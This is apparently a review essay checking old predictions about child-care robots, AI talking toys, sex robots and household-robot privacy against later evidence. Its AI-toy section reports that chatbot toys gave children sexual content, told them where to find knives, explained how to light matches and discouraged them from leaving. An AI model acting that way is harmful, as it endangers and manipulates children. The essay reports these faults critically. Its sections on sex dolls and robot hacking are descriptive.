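A robot that minds a two-year-old has to notice that she is about to climb a bookcase and stop her without hurting her. Robots failed at this, and companies have not managed to sell families one that can do it, even though parents would have obvious uses for it. Sony stopped developing QRIO in 2006, two years before Sharkey cited it, and never put it on sale. NEC later used PaPeRo's successors to check on old people living alone. Moxie, a talking robot for children, could never supervise anyone, and it stopped working after its maker closed.

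The law also discourages parents from leaving young children alone. Sharkey and Sharkey described a British case in which two parents each received a two-year prison sentence for leaving their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, although there was no evidence of physical harm. The Sharkeys feared that neglect would be harder to prove if a robot could watch a child and call her parents home within minutes. Without such a robot, this legal deterrent remained.

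The condition in the warning therefore never came about, and nobody knows whether long periods of robot care would cause attachment disorders.

### How children treat robots

Researchers have tested how children respond to robots in short sessions. In a 2006 study that the Sharkeys cited, Kahn and colleagues compared how preschool children treated the robot dog Aibo and a stuffed toy dog. The children said similar things about both, and roughly two-thirds attributed mental states to Aibo. But they treated the two differently, mistreating the stuffed dog 184 times and Aibo only 39 times.

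In 2012 Kahn and colleagues published "Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now", an experiment with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet, while the operators made it protest that it was afraid of the dark. In interviews afterwards, most children said Robovie had feelings and could be their friend. Slightly more than half said it was wrong to put the robot in the closet. But most did not think it had a right to freedom, and they accepted that people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to treat it as a social being.

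These children were older than the ones the Sharkeys worried about. Humans supplied Robovie's social skills, so the experiment shows how children responded to a robot more capable than any that families could buy at the time.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether robots could influence children's answers. The study adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge which of several lines matches another in length after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. When 43 children aged seven to nine did the task alone, they got 87% right. When three small humanoid robots gave wrong answers, the children's score fell to 75%, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults went along with other people's wrong answers but not with the robots'.

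The children still usually relied on what they saw, and a wrong answer about a line had no consequences. But the result suggests that what a robot says can influence a child even when she has good reason to doubt it.

### What the talking toys said

A stuffed bear that listens and answers is a social robot by the definitions used for early ones, even if it cannot walk. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first yearly safety survey by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, to include such toys. The group tested a stuffed rocket called Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma, and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, some of these toys for children aged 3 to 12 discussed sexual topics in depth or explained where to find matches and knives. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two of the toys sometimes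 discouraged testers from leaving.

PIRG tested seven toys the next year. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. In 2010 Sharkey and Sharkey had expected robots to be overprotective, and had asked whether a robot should be allowed to take matches out of a child's hands.

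Other testers found similar faults. In a January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (cited in Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). NBC News found that a plush cat sold for "safe roleplay" described massacres and gang rape (reported in Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*).

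These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often children hear it. The share of bad answers depends heavily on the questions that testers choose. A three-year-old is unlikely to ask about bondage, though she might well ask where the matches are. The faults can be partly fixed. Kumma's maker suspended sales after the 2025 tests, and in 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time. Alilo's bunny, however, failed in both years.

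The privacy findings depend less on the questions. Daily Voice reports that the Grok rocket and a robotic pet made by Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The robotic pet also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode that was supposed to prevent it. The Sharkeys had worried about adults secretly watching a child who thought she was alone with her robot friend, though they had mainly parents in mind.

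There is much less evidence about attachment. In *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, Klein (2026) reports that Common Sense Media advised parents to keep the toys away from children under five and to use "extreme caution" with those aged 6 to 13. This advice is based on risk and does not show that the toys have damaged children's relationships. According to The National (2025), PIRG itself saw possible benefits for learning, citing research in which chatbots helped children with language and literacy.

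It is also unclear how many families own these toys. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reported in late 2025 that companies sold them mostly online and that they were more popular in Asia than elsewhere. A year later, campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. A listing may have thousands of buyers or none, so this count gives little idea of sales.

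### California's ban and Amazon's withdrawal

California passed the most far-reaching law. State senator Steve Padilla introduced a four-year moratorium in January 2026, and the state Assembly voted 74 to 1 for it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The governor signed it on 10 September. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling toys for children under 16 that contain a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). An earlier version of the bill covered everyone under 18.

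The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a toy with no memory of earlier chats is still legal. Padilla's office said the pause would give the state time to write safety rules. The ban could also face a federal challenge, since President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws shortly before Padilla introduced the bill, according to Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026).

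Shops acted sooner. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the plush cat in November 2026 after NBC contacted them. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. By 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, according to the campaign group Fairplay, which said Amazon had missed a few. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. On the same day, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that consumer advocates were urging other states to pass bans.

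### Is this what the Sharkeys warned about?

Talking toys mostly fall outside Sharkey and Sharkey's warning, which was about robots that could protect a child so well that her parents felt able to leave. A talking bunny can't protect a child, and Sharkey and Sharkey wrote that they had no ethical objection to robots as toys. The case for California's law also rested largely on what chatbots say. A California State Assembly analysis cites the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a companion chatbot, and toys that gave advice about sex and knives, which a toy can do even when a parent is in the next room.

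But some of the Sharkeys' reasoning does apply to AI toys. They pointed out that a child playing with a teddy bear decides what it thinks and says, whereas a robot acts on its own and leaves less to her imagination. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) makes almost the same point, that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Fairplay's Rachel Franz told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that AI toys could displace the human interaction that children need. Her concern is a milder form of the Sharkeys', and researchers could test it by recording how long children use the toys, whether an adult is present and what the children would otherwise be doing.

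Bryson's prediction about disclaimers also looks shrewd. Many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. This mismatch resembles the disclaimer she imagined on the box, although it does not show that parents used the toys as babysitters.

The old worry about absent parents and the new one about content may also make each other worse. PIRG found that the safety filters of the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations continued. A child left alone with such a toy all afternoon is more likely to talk to it long enough for the filters to fail, with no adult there to hear what the toy says.

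| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Robots able to mind children for long periods within 5 to 15 years (Sharkey and Sharkey) | Wrong, if the window counts as a date |
| Robots able to converse convincingly with young children within 5 to 10 years (Sharkey and Sharkey) | Wrong about the date; toys could do it by 2025 |
| Young children left mainly to robots will develop attachment problems (Sharkey; Sharkey and Sharkey) | Untested |
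| A couple of hours a day with a robot is no worse than television (Sharkey and Sharkey) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Children will treat robots as friends with feelings (Sharkey and Sharkey) | Borne out |
| Robots may record children who think they are alone with a friend (Sharkey and Sharkey) | Borne out in another technology, AI toys |
| Children with part-time robot carers will still bond mainly with humans (Petters and colleagues) | Undecided for lack of data |
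| Makers will sell robots as entertainment and parents will use them for childcare (Bryson) | Undecided for lack of data |

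## Did sex robots become common, and did they do the good or harm predicted?

Sex robots did not become common. Companies began selling working models in 2018, about five years later than David Levy, their best-known advocate, had predicted, and few people have bought one. Researchers therefore could not test whether the robots relieve loneliness and reduce prostitution, as Levy hoped, or encourage men to treat women as things, as Kathleen Richardson feared. Most of the evidence on effects comes from owners of sex dolls, who are easier to find.

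### "Within five years"

In June 2006 Henrik Christensen, who chaired the robotics network EURON, told The Economist that people would be having sex with robots "in the next five years". He expected the machines to be basic, but thought people who had sex with inflatable dolls would welcome anything that moved. Levy, a British AI researcher and chess master, put the remark at the front of his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*.

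Levy gave several deadlines. In 2007 and 2008, he told people who asked that the first sex robots would probably be on sale within two or three years, according to Cheok, Karunanayaka and Zhang (2017) in *Lovotics*. Shortly before the book came out, Computerworld's *Researcher* reported his view that people would have sexual relationships with robots "perhaps within five years". In June 2008, he told the news agency AFP that robots should be on the market as sex toys within five years (reprinted in *Yee-haw!*, 2008).

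The Ottawa Citizen reported his most confident statement on 23 June 2008, quoting him as telling an audience it was "inevitable that within five years, people will be having sex with robots". Martin's *Satisfaction Guaranteed* used the quotation to introduce spoof wedding announcements from 2050.

"People will be having sex with robots" is a weak claim, because a handful of people would make it true. Levy also set a low standard for the machine. In Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot*, he described a "fairly primitive sex robot" as a doll with parts from a vibrator and basic speech electronics. A hobbyist may well have built one by 2013 without making it public. Levy's forecast that companies would be selling sex robots by then is a fairer test.

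### Roxxxy, Harmony and the market

At first Levy seemed to be right. On 9 January 2010 Douglas Hines, an entrepreneur from New Jersey, presented the talking robot Roxxxy at a trade show in Las Vegas. Hines claimed on his website that the robot could hold a discussion, feel its owner's touch and have an orgasm. When somebody touched its hand at the launch, it said it liked holding hands, a response that Cheok and colleagues point out required only a sensor and a recording.

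Hines began taking orders the next month at $6,495 and claimed about 4,000 advance orders, but no customer ever came forward. The 2020 review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, by Döring, Mohseni and Walter, concluded that Roxxxy was probably never more than an overhyped prototype.

Cheok and colleagues knew about the missing customers, yet they called Roxxxy's launch "a vindication" of Levy's forecast. The launch was weak support for the forecast, since a company can launch a product without ever delivering it. Levy himself told a London conference in December 2016 that the first sexbots were coming "some time next year", according to Space Daily's *Sex and marriage with robots*. If Roxxxy had fulfilled his forecast, sexbots would already have existed for seven years.

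Abyss Creations, the maker of RealDoll, launched its robot Harmony in 2018, followed by Solana and the male Henry. Samantha, from the Spanish company Synthea Amatus, and Emma, from the British-Chinese company AI Tech UK, also went on sale in 2018. Döring and her colleagues describe all of them as dolls with very limited AI and interactive features. Harmony could talk and move its head and face, but the rest of its body was an ordinary doll's. Press reports before its launch gave a price of about $15,000, well above that of a basic RealDoll.

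Sales of sex robots seem to be small, though there are no reliable totals. The Chinese manufacturer that Business Insider described was selling AI dolls at a rate of about 250 a year in 2026. Dolls without electronics are much more common, judging by the two German surveys.

Christensen's assumption that any movement would be an improvement may have been wrong. Doll owners on RealDoll's online forum invent detailed personalities and histories for their dolls, and a robot that repeats a few stock phrases could spoil them. Davecat, an American who has lived with a RealDoll since 1998 and calls it his wife, told a psychoanalyst that the artificiality of dolls was "a huge draw" for him. Price and weight probably matter too. A female RealDoll already weighs about 30 kilograms and needs regular care and repair.

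The sexologist Yvonne Fulbright made a better forecast than Christensen or Levy. In early 2008 she told AFP, in a report carried by the Mail & Guardian, that sex robots would probably find a niche market but carry "a real stigma". A survey of 345 American students, most of them women, suggests that the stigma already applies to dolls. Only 8% said they would use a sex doll, and 17% could understand someone who did.

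Levy also misjudged which part of the robot would be hardest to build. He thought a machine for sex would be much simpler than a good companion, and called conversation "the most difficult of all". He predicted that robots would be capable of interesting conversation in 15 years, which meant late 2022. His timing was almost exactly right, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but ChatGPT is software, and some people now have romances with chatbots that have no body. Building an affordable body that moves well has been much harder than building software that can converse.

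### The forecasts for 2050

Levy's main forecast was that by 2050 people would be falling in love with robots and marrying them "in large numbers". He told Choi in an interview that he would be astounded if he were completely wrong, though he allowed for an error of a few years (Choi, in *Humans Marrying Robots?*). He still expected most people to love and have sex with other people. At the end of 2016 he repeated his prediction that marriage to robots would be legal by 2050 (Berenson 2016, in *Humans Marrying Robots?*).

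His main argument about the law was that marriage had already changed in ways earlier generations would have thought absurd. Many American states once banned marriage between people of different races, and a century ago the idea of two men marrying would have seemed mad. These examples show that marriage law can change quickly, but those reforms let more adults marry each other. A robot without a mind cannot agree to a marriage or take on its duties, so lawmakers would first have to decide that only one partner needs to. Helen Fisher, an anthropologist who studies romantic love, thought people could feel deeply attached to a robot but found the idea of legally marrying one ridiculous.

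The British scholar Dylan Evans told AFP that people value a partner's love partly because the partner chose them and could leave, and that a robot can do neither. A company could build a robot that could reject its owner, he said, but it would be "a very difficult robot to sell". Levy answered that owners could set how much their robot disagreed with them. That might make the robot less boring, but its owner would still know that it would never leave.

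*Robots, men and sex tourism* (Yeoman and Mars, 2012) imagines Amsterdam's red-light district in 2050, where the city council licenses a club called Yub-Yum and about 100 androids serve business travellers for an entry fee of €10,000. Yeoman and Mars wrote that they were pushing "plausibility to the limit", but also stated flatly that android prostitutes "will" take over the district. To show the idea was realistic, they cited Christensen's forecast of sex with robots "in five years" without giving its date. Those five years had run out four months before they submitted the paper in October 2011.

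A later article, *Sex Robots*, cites Yeoman and Mars's scenario to support the statement that sex robots "will soon be a part of the sex tourism market". But they had described one possible future nearly forty years away, so their scenario is no reason to expect this soon.

In 2015, the British futurologist Ian Pearson wrote a report on the future of sex for Bondara, a sex toy retailer. IBTimes UK reported that he expected some wealthy people to use some forms of robot sex as early as 2025, and that robot sex would overtake sex between humans by 2050. Pearson himself wrote more cautiously that robot sex "won't have much chance" of overtaking human sex until 2050, which doesn't commit him to it ever happening.

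The Sun turned the report into a headline saying women would be having more sex with robots than with men by 2025. In Know Your Meme's *Futurologist Who Predicted We'd Be 'Having Sex With Robots By 2025'* (2024), Pearson complained that the tabloids had distorted his date. He still thought robots might catch up with humans by 2050.

Pearson's report also predicted that the British sex toy market would grow sevenfold by 2050, to £1 billion. The market was growing by 6% a year, and 35 years of such growth gives

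1.06³⁵ ≈ 7.7

so the figure does little more than extend the existing trend. It is also hard to reconcile with his forecast about robots. If a robot cost £5,000 and lasted ten years, each owner would spend £500 a year, and a market of £1 billion could supply only two million owners even if nobody bought anything else. In a country of nearly 70 million people, robot sex could not overtake human sex on that budget unless the robots became extremely cheap or people shared them.

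### Would robots replace prostitution or encourage it?

Levy based much of his case on a comparison with prostitution. He told Choi that men pay for sex because they want variety, particular experiences or sex without commitment, and that a robot could offer all of these. He noted in his book that brothels in Japan and South Korea already hired out dolls for the same price as a human prostitute. He expected robots to reduce prostitution and to comfort people who could not form relationships. He asked whether it was not better for someone to have a robot that acted as if it loved them than to be "lonely and sad and miserable".

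Sherry Turkle replied with her usual objection to robot companions, that people who fear intimacy need practice with other people. Her objection is about what happens over years, so an owner's happiness in the first few months could not refute it.

Yeoman and Mars predicted larger benefits. In their scenario, android brothels remove "all health and human trafficking problems" from Amsterdam's sex industry. Human sex workers also complain that they cannot compete on price, although the androids' club charges €10,000. At that price, most customers would still look for a human, and traffickers would still have a market. The health claim is also doubtful. A medical case published in 1993 describes a sailor who caught gonorrhoea from an inflatable doll he had secretly borrowed from a colleague. Robots would be safer only if the brothel cleaned them properly after each use.

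In *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, the 2015 paper that launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots, Richardson accepted Levy's comparison with prostitution but drew the opposite conclusion, predicting that the robots would reinforce inequality between men and women. She argued that in prostitution only the buyer's feelings and wishes count, and he treats the seller as a thing. She quoted men who had paid for sex, including one who compared it to "renting a girlfriend or wife". A robot suits this relationship because it has no feelings to consider. The campaign also claimed that sex robots "will further reduce human empathy", according to Alphr's *Sex robots*.

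She also pointed out that prostitution had not declined even though vibrators, blow-up dolls and RealDolls were already on sale. As the internet grew, the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000.

These figures do not show that artificial substitutes fail, because we don't know how many men would have paid for sex if dolls had not existed. If the figure for 2000 would otherwise have been 10%, dolls reduced prostitution even though it rose. The internet is also a poor model for a robot, because it helps buyers find sellers and a robot does not. Levy's evidence is limited in the same way. The doll brothels show that some men will pay for a doll, but not whether those men then paid for fewer women. Researchers could compare cities before and after a doll brothel opened, but nobody seems to have done so.

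The computer scientist Kate Devlin agreed with part of Richardson's criticism. Her article *In defence of sex machines* (The Conversation, 2015) supported discussing gender in robotics but opposed a ban. Devlin and others have argued that sex robots need not look like a stereotyped woman, so the sexism lies in particular designs. This answers the objection to the robots' appearance better than it answers the worry about empathy, because a robot of any shape has no wishes that its user must respect.

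### What researchers have measured

Döring and her colleagues searched five databases in August 2019 and found 98 academic publications on sex robots. Only 12 were empirical, and none studied people who used one. Most of the 12 were small online surveys of attitudes. The three experiments tested how women felt about a partner's imagined infidelity with a robot, where people looked in pictures of robots and humans, and how people reacted to touching a robot that was not built for sex. No observational or experimental study had used a sex robot, and none had observed people with sex dolls.

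The attitude surveys are a poor guide to sales because people can express interest in a robot without paying $15,000 for one. In one American sample of 100 people, 40% of the men and 17% of the women said they would try a sex robot. Times Higher Education's *The sexbots are coming* reports Jessica Szczuka's finding that just over 40% of 263 heterosexual men "could imagine" buying one within five years. She concluded that the market was more than a fringe group. Yet only a small minority in the large German survey had ever used a doll or a robot.

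More recent work has not filled the gap. *A Scoping Review of Sociological Literature on Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (D'Errico, 2026) examined 130 texts published between 2000 and 2024 and found that 64.6% were not empirical. The review left out purely psychological, clinical, legal and engineering studies, so this figure does not cover the whole field. Seventy per cent of the texts were about robots and 21.5% about dolls, although far more people own dolls. Authors also disagreed more about robots, taking a critical view in 31.9% of the texts on them, while almost two-thirds of the texts on dolls were mainly descriptive.

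Researchers who want to study real users have therefore turned to doll owners. One survey of 52 members of an online forum, with an average age of 43, found no sign that their mental health or satisfaction with life was below average. About a fifth of the men had a human partner. In another survey, of 83 forum members, 57% described their relationship with the doll as companionship and 47% as loving. These answers fit Levy's hope that an artificial partner can comfort people, but the surveys may have missed people who were disappointed with a doll, sold it and left the forum.

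Individual cases differ. A psychoanalyst described a patient she called Jack, who bought a RealDoll for more than $10,000 after two failed marriages and treated it as his girlfriend for two years. During therapy he became more confident, put the doll away and went back to relationships with women. Davecat, by contrast, planned to buy more dolls. Turkle could cite Davecat in support of her view and Levy could cite Jack, although therapy may also explain why Jack changed.

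Harper, Lievesley and Wanless came closer to testing Richardson's fear by comparing how 158 doll owners and 135 non-owners answered questionnaires on personality, attitudes to women and willingness to commit sexual aggression. The owners reported less willingness to commit sexual aggression, but they were more likely to see women as impossible to understand. The result does not support the idea that doll owners are especially dangerous, nor does it show that dolls make men safer, because the two groups may have differed before anybody bought a doll.

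Desbuleux and Fuss also asked whether owners who treat their dolls as more human are more hostile to women. A correlation could not show whether dolls cause hostility either, because a man might become hostile after years with a doll that never disagrees, or might buy one because he already disliked women.

Hanson's *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study* lists three common weaknesses in this research: small samples, few measures and biased recruitment, often through doll forums. Forum members are probably more enthusiastic than other owners. They also know that campaigners want to ban some of these products, so they have a reason to present themselves well. A better study would question buyers before their doll arrived and again a year later, and compare them with similar people who had not bought one. Even then, the results might not apply to robots that talk and respond.

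### Childlike dolls and robots

The fiercest dispute is over dolls and robots that look like children. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested that childlike robots might help treat paedophiles, much as methadone helps treat people addicted to heroin. Opponents expect that users would rehearse abuse and become more likely to commit it. There is no good evidence that using such dolls or robots has either effect.

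Lawmakers have mostly sided with the opponents. British courts have convicted people for importing childlike dolls. Australia made possessing one a federal crime in 2019, and Germany banned making, selling and owning them in 2021. Florida and several other US states have passed bans. The US House of Representatives passed a federal bill, the CREEPER Act, but the Senate did not, and a congressman introduced a new version in September 2020, according to De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*.

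These laws do not rest on measured effects. In *Sex Doll Ownership*, Harper and Lievesley (2020) found that earlier papers and government reports typically concluded there was no empirical evidence about doll ownership, then recommended restrictions until some existed. The three academic papers on childlike dolls in Döring and her colleagues' review all called for a ban, mainly on the assumption that using a doll would lead to real abuse.

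A ban can still be reasonable without such evidence. Most people would think that even a small chance of a doll leading somebody to abuse a child outweighs the buyer's interest in owning it. Some arguments for a ban do not depend on how a doll affects the user's later behaviour. For example, a manufacturer could model a doll on a real child, or an abuser could use one to groom a victim. But a ban also makes the missing evidence harder to collect, including any evidence that Arkin's idea is right, because owners who risk prison are unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

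| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People having sex with robots by 2011 (Christensen) | Wrong, judging by products on sale |
| Sex robots on the market by 2013 at the latest (Levy) | Wrong, by about five years |
| Robots capable of interesting conversation by 2022 (Levy) | Borne out in another technology, chatbots |
| A niche market, with stigma (Fulbright) | Borne out |
| Some wealthy people using forms of robot sex from 2025 (Pearson) | Borne out, though such robots had been on sale since 2018 |
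| Love and legal marriage with robots by 2050 (Levy) | Not yet due |
| Android prostitutes dominant in Amsterdam by 2050 (Yeoman and Mars) | Not yet due |
| Robot sex overtaking human sex by about 2050 (Pearson) | Not yet due |
| Sex robots will relieve loneliness (Levy) | Untested |
| Sex robots will reduce prostitution or trafficking (Levy; Yeoman and Mars) | Untested |
| Sex robots will reduce empathy and reinforce inequality between men and women (Richardson) | Untested |
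| Childlike robots could help to treat paedophiles (Arkin) | Untested |
| Childlike dolls make real abuse more likely (supporters of bans) | Undecided for lack of data |

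## Did harm come from the companies behind the robots?

Most warnings about robots for care, childhood and sex concern what the machine does to its user. But a robot with a camera and an internet connection also exposes its owner to the company that runs it, and to anyone who breaks into that company's servers. Security researchers described this danger accurately in 2009, although many of the later cases involved vacuum cleaners rather than the companions and carers that ethicists had in mind. Owners of companion robots also faced a simpler problem when companies closed and the robots stopped working.

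### Breaking into three household robots

In October 2008, computer scientists at the University of Washington bought three consumer robots and tried to hack into them. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) describes the results. Rovio, which cost about $350, was a webcam on wheels that an adult could steer around the house over the internet. Spykee, which cost about $300, was a similar robot for children. RoboSapien V2, a toy humanoid, could pick up small objects but could not transmit video.

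Rovio was the easiest to spy through. It came without a password, and even after the researchers set one, anybody who could reach the robot over the network could still watch and listen. It made no sound to warn the family that somebody had logged on. Spykee chimed, but an intruder could quickly turn its speaker down. Spykee also didn't check who was at the other end of a remote connection, so an attacker could relay messages between the parent and the robot, posing as each to the other, and collect the password.

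An intruder can drive a robot into a child's bedroom, whereas a fixed webcam shows only what is in front of it. An intruder can also use two robots together to do harm that neither could do alone. The researchers steered RoboSapien to pick up a set of keys and filmed them through Rovio's camera, since earlier work had shown that a picture can be enough to copy a key. A manufacturer that tested only its own product would have missed this danger.

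Denning and colleagues also imagined attackers using a robot to trip an old person, confuse someone with dementia, exploit a child's bond with it, or chase the family dog while the owner was out. They gave no probabilities, but they expected household robots to become much more capable within 5 to 10 years and wanted manufacturers to act before insecure ones became common. They suggested publishing security ratings for robots, like safety ratings for cars.

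### What people tell a robot

The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote a chapter on robots and privacy for *Robot Ethics*, a collection that Lin announced in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press* (2011). In a summary on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, Calo predicted that robots would enter homes "within the next few years" and affect privacy in three ways. Two of these were making surveillance easier and giving hackers and governments a new way into the home. He thought strict policies and better security could limit both problems.

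Calo was also concerned that people react to a humanlike machine as if somebody were there, so a robot might spoil a person's solitude even if it recorded nothing. If it did record, the result would be unusually revealing. Calo thought a record of conversations with a social machine might "make a psychotherapist jealous", whereas few people care who sees the data from their washing machine. In the abstract of his chapter, he adds that privacy law would sometimes offer little remedy.

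Some evidence suggests that people confide in robots when they are vulnerable. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which people told a robot more about their lives when they felt stressed or lonely. They also spoke with 22 participants in Cambridge about robots that coach people in wellbeing. One group said they would not use such a robot if their employer could see the data, and worried about having to "perform a type of wellness". Twenty-two people cannot represent the public, but their answers suggest that who holds the data may matter as much as what the robot does.

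The Sharkeys applied the same concern to old people in *Granny and the robots*. An operator might steer a robot around a woman's flat before she was dressed, and she might prefer it to do the equivalent of knocking first. If she had Alzheimer's disease, she might forget that it was watching. Hard drives could already store a recording of the rest of her life, and the Sharkeys asked whether her family should be allowed to consent to the recording for her. They also described a Matsushita retirement home in Osaka that had tried out robot teddy bears. The bears timed residents' answers to spoken questions and could alert staff to changes. Residents might think they were just chatting with the bear and not realize they were being tested.

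Eggleston and colleagues found that monitoring robots did spread in Japanese nursing homes. But they studied staffing and care, so their research does not show whether residents had agreed to the monitoring or minded it.

### One login for thousands of homes

The attacks that Denning and colleagues demonstrated mostly targeted one household at a time, often from within range of its wireless network. Many newer robots send video, maps and commands through their makers' servers so that owners can control them from a phone. The server has to check both that the person logging in is a customer and that the robot she requests is hers. If the company leaves out the second check, one customer can access thousands of other people's robots.

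DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, failed to secure the servers for its Romo robot vacuum. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal only wanted to steer his own Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI, and found that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. Tom's Hardware reports that DJI fixed it within weeks and that he later collected a $30,000 reward.

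A similar flaw in Shark robot vacuums affected many more machines. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that a certificate extracted from one machine could open others, exposing camera feeds, home maps and wifi passwords. In 24 hours, a researcher called Tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 devices responded to a test command. According to CyberInsider, the manufacturer, SharkNinja, acknowledged the researcher's report in March 2026. But it did not fix the flaw until 20 July, a week after the researcher published it.

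Neither figure is a count of victims. The review site Vacuum Wars notes that there is no public evidence that anyone used the Shark flaw against customers, and that the researcher did not test each device.

Strangers took over some Ecovacs vacuums in May 2024. Global News reports that Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, was watching television with his family when his vacuum began making sounds like a broken radio signal. The sounds came from a person, who then yelled racial slurs through the speaker. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes similar attacks in El Paso and in Los Angeles, where hackers used a vacuum to chase a dog around the house. Denning and colleagues had imagined attacks almost exactly like these 15 years earlier.

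Nobody knows how many Ecovacs machines the hackers reached. Ecovacs said it had found no evidence that they obtained passwords by breaching its systems, according to Deccan Herald. But Cyber Daily reports that journalists at the Australian broadcaster ABC took over the same model's camera. The alarm meant to tell the owner that the camera was on did not sound. In 2009, the Washington researchers had also identified silence as one of Rovio's faults.

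Private photos taken by iRobot's Roomba vacuums leaked without a hack. In 2020, test versions of the vacuums photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet. iRobot sent more than two million images to Scale AI, a company that pays workers to label pictures for training software. HotHardware reports that contractors in Venezuela posted some of them on Facebook and other sites. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that, according to iRobot, the users had signed agreements to send it their recordings, but that did not mean they had agreed to have the pictures posted on Facebook. Mozilla had paid a security firm to test a Roomba in 2022, and the firm found no problems. Testing the machine could not have revealed this leak, because it happened after the pictures had left the home.

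### Leaks from toys

Connected toys have also had security failures. In February 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the maker of CloudPets, stuffed animals that passed voice messages between parents and children, had left a database open on the internet, exposing more than 800,000 accounts and about two million recordings. The same month, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, as a concealed listening device. Anyone nearby could connect to the doll by Bluetooth. In January 2026, researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read more than 50,000 conversations between children and a stuffed toy made by Bondu.

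Four of these seven cases involved cleaning robots. Cayla and Bondu's toy count as social robots because they answer the child, while CloudPets only carried messages. These counts don't establish which kind is riskier, because the cases are only examples and people own far more robot vacuums than social robots. The cases do support Calo's distinction, since a stolen floor plan might help a burglar, but a child's conversations with a toy reveal what she likes and fears.

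### When the servers went off

Jibo was a talking tabletop robot for the home that went on sale in 2017 for about $900. Its maker ran out of money, and in March 2019 the robots told their owners that the servers would soon be shut down. The robots thanked the families for having them around, then danced. Some owners told reporters they were grieving, and one man's granddaughter wrote her robot a farewell letter. The company had made the end of an online service seem like a death by having the robot deliver the news. Gamboa notes that new funding announced in 2020 does not appear to have led to any updates.

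Moxie's end was more abrupt. Embodied, which made the $800 robot to help children develop social and emotional skills, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Gamboa writes that the company offered neither refunds nor a plan to keep the servers running. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the news, and some posted videos of their children crying. The videos don't show how many children were upset or for how long.

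Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners replace the company's servers with a computer at home. Parents could keep using the robot if they were able to install the software and pay for access to a language model, but this was little help to those who had bought Moxie because it needed no technical setup.

How much owners lose when a robot's maker fails depends on the robot's design. Cozmo, a small toy robot from Anki, ran through a phone app, so it still worked after Anki closed in 2019. When the vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023, its parent company promised five years of online service but ended it after about two and a half. Owners lost the app but could still start the vacuum by pressing a button. A companion robot that depends on a server to hold a conversation would lose that ability when the server shut down.

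Selling a robot company can keep its robots working, but their data may then pass to an owner the customers did not choose. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that made its vacuums.

### Funerals for Aibo

The first Aibo did not depend on a server, so its decline was slower. Sony kept repairing the robot dogs until 2014. A-Fun, a Japanese company founded by former Sony employees, took over some of the repairs but had to get parts from other Aibos. From 2015 it held funerals for donated dogs at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, before taking them apart. By spring 2018 the temple had held services for about 800 of them.

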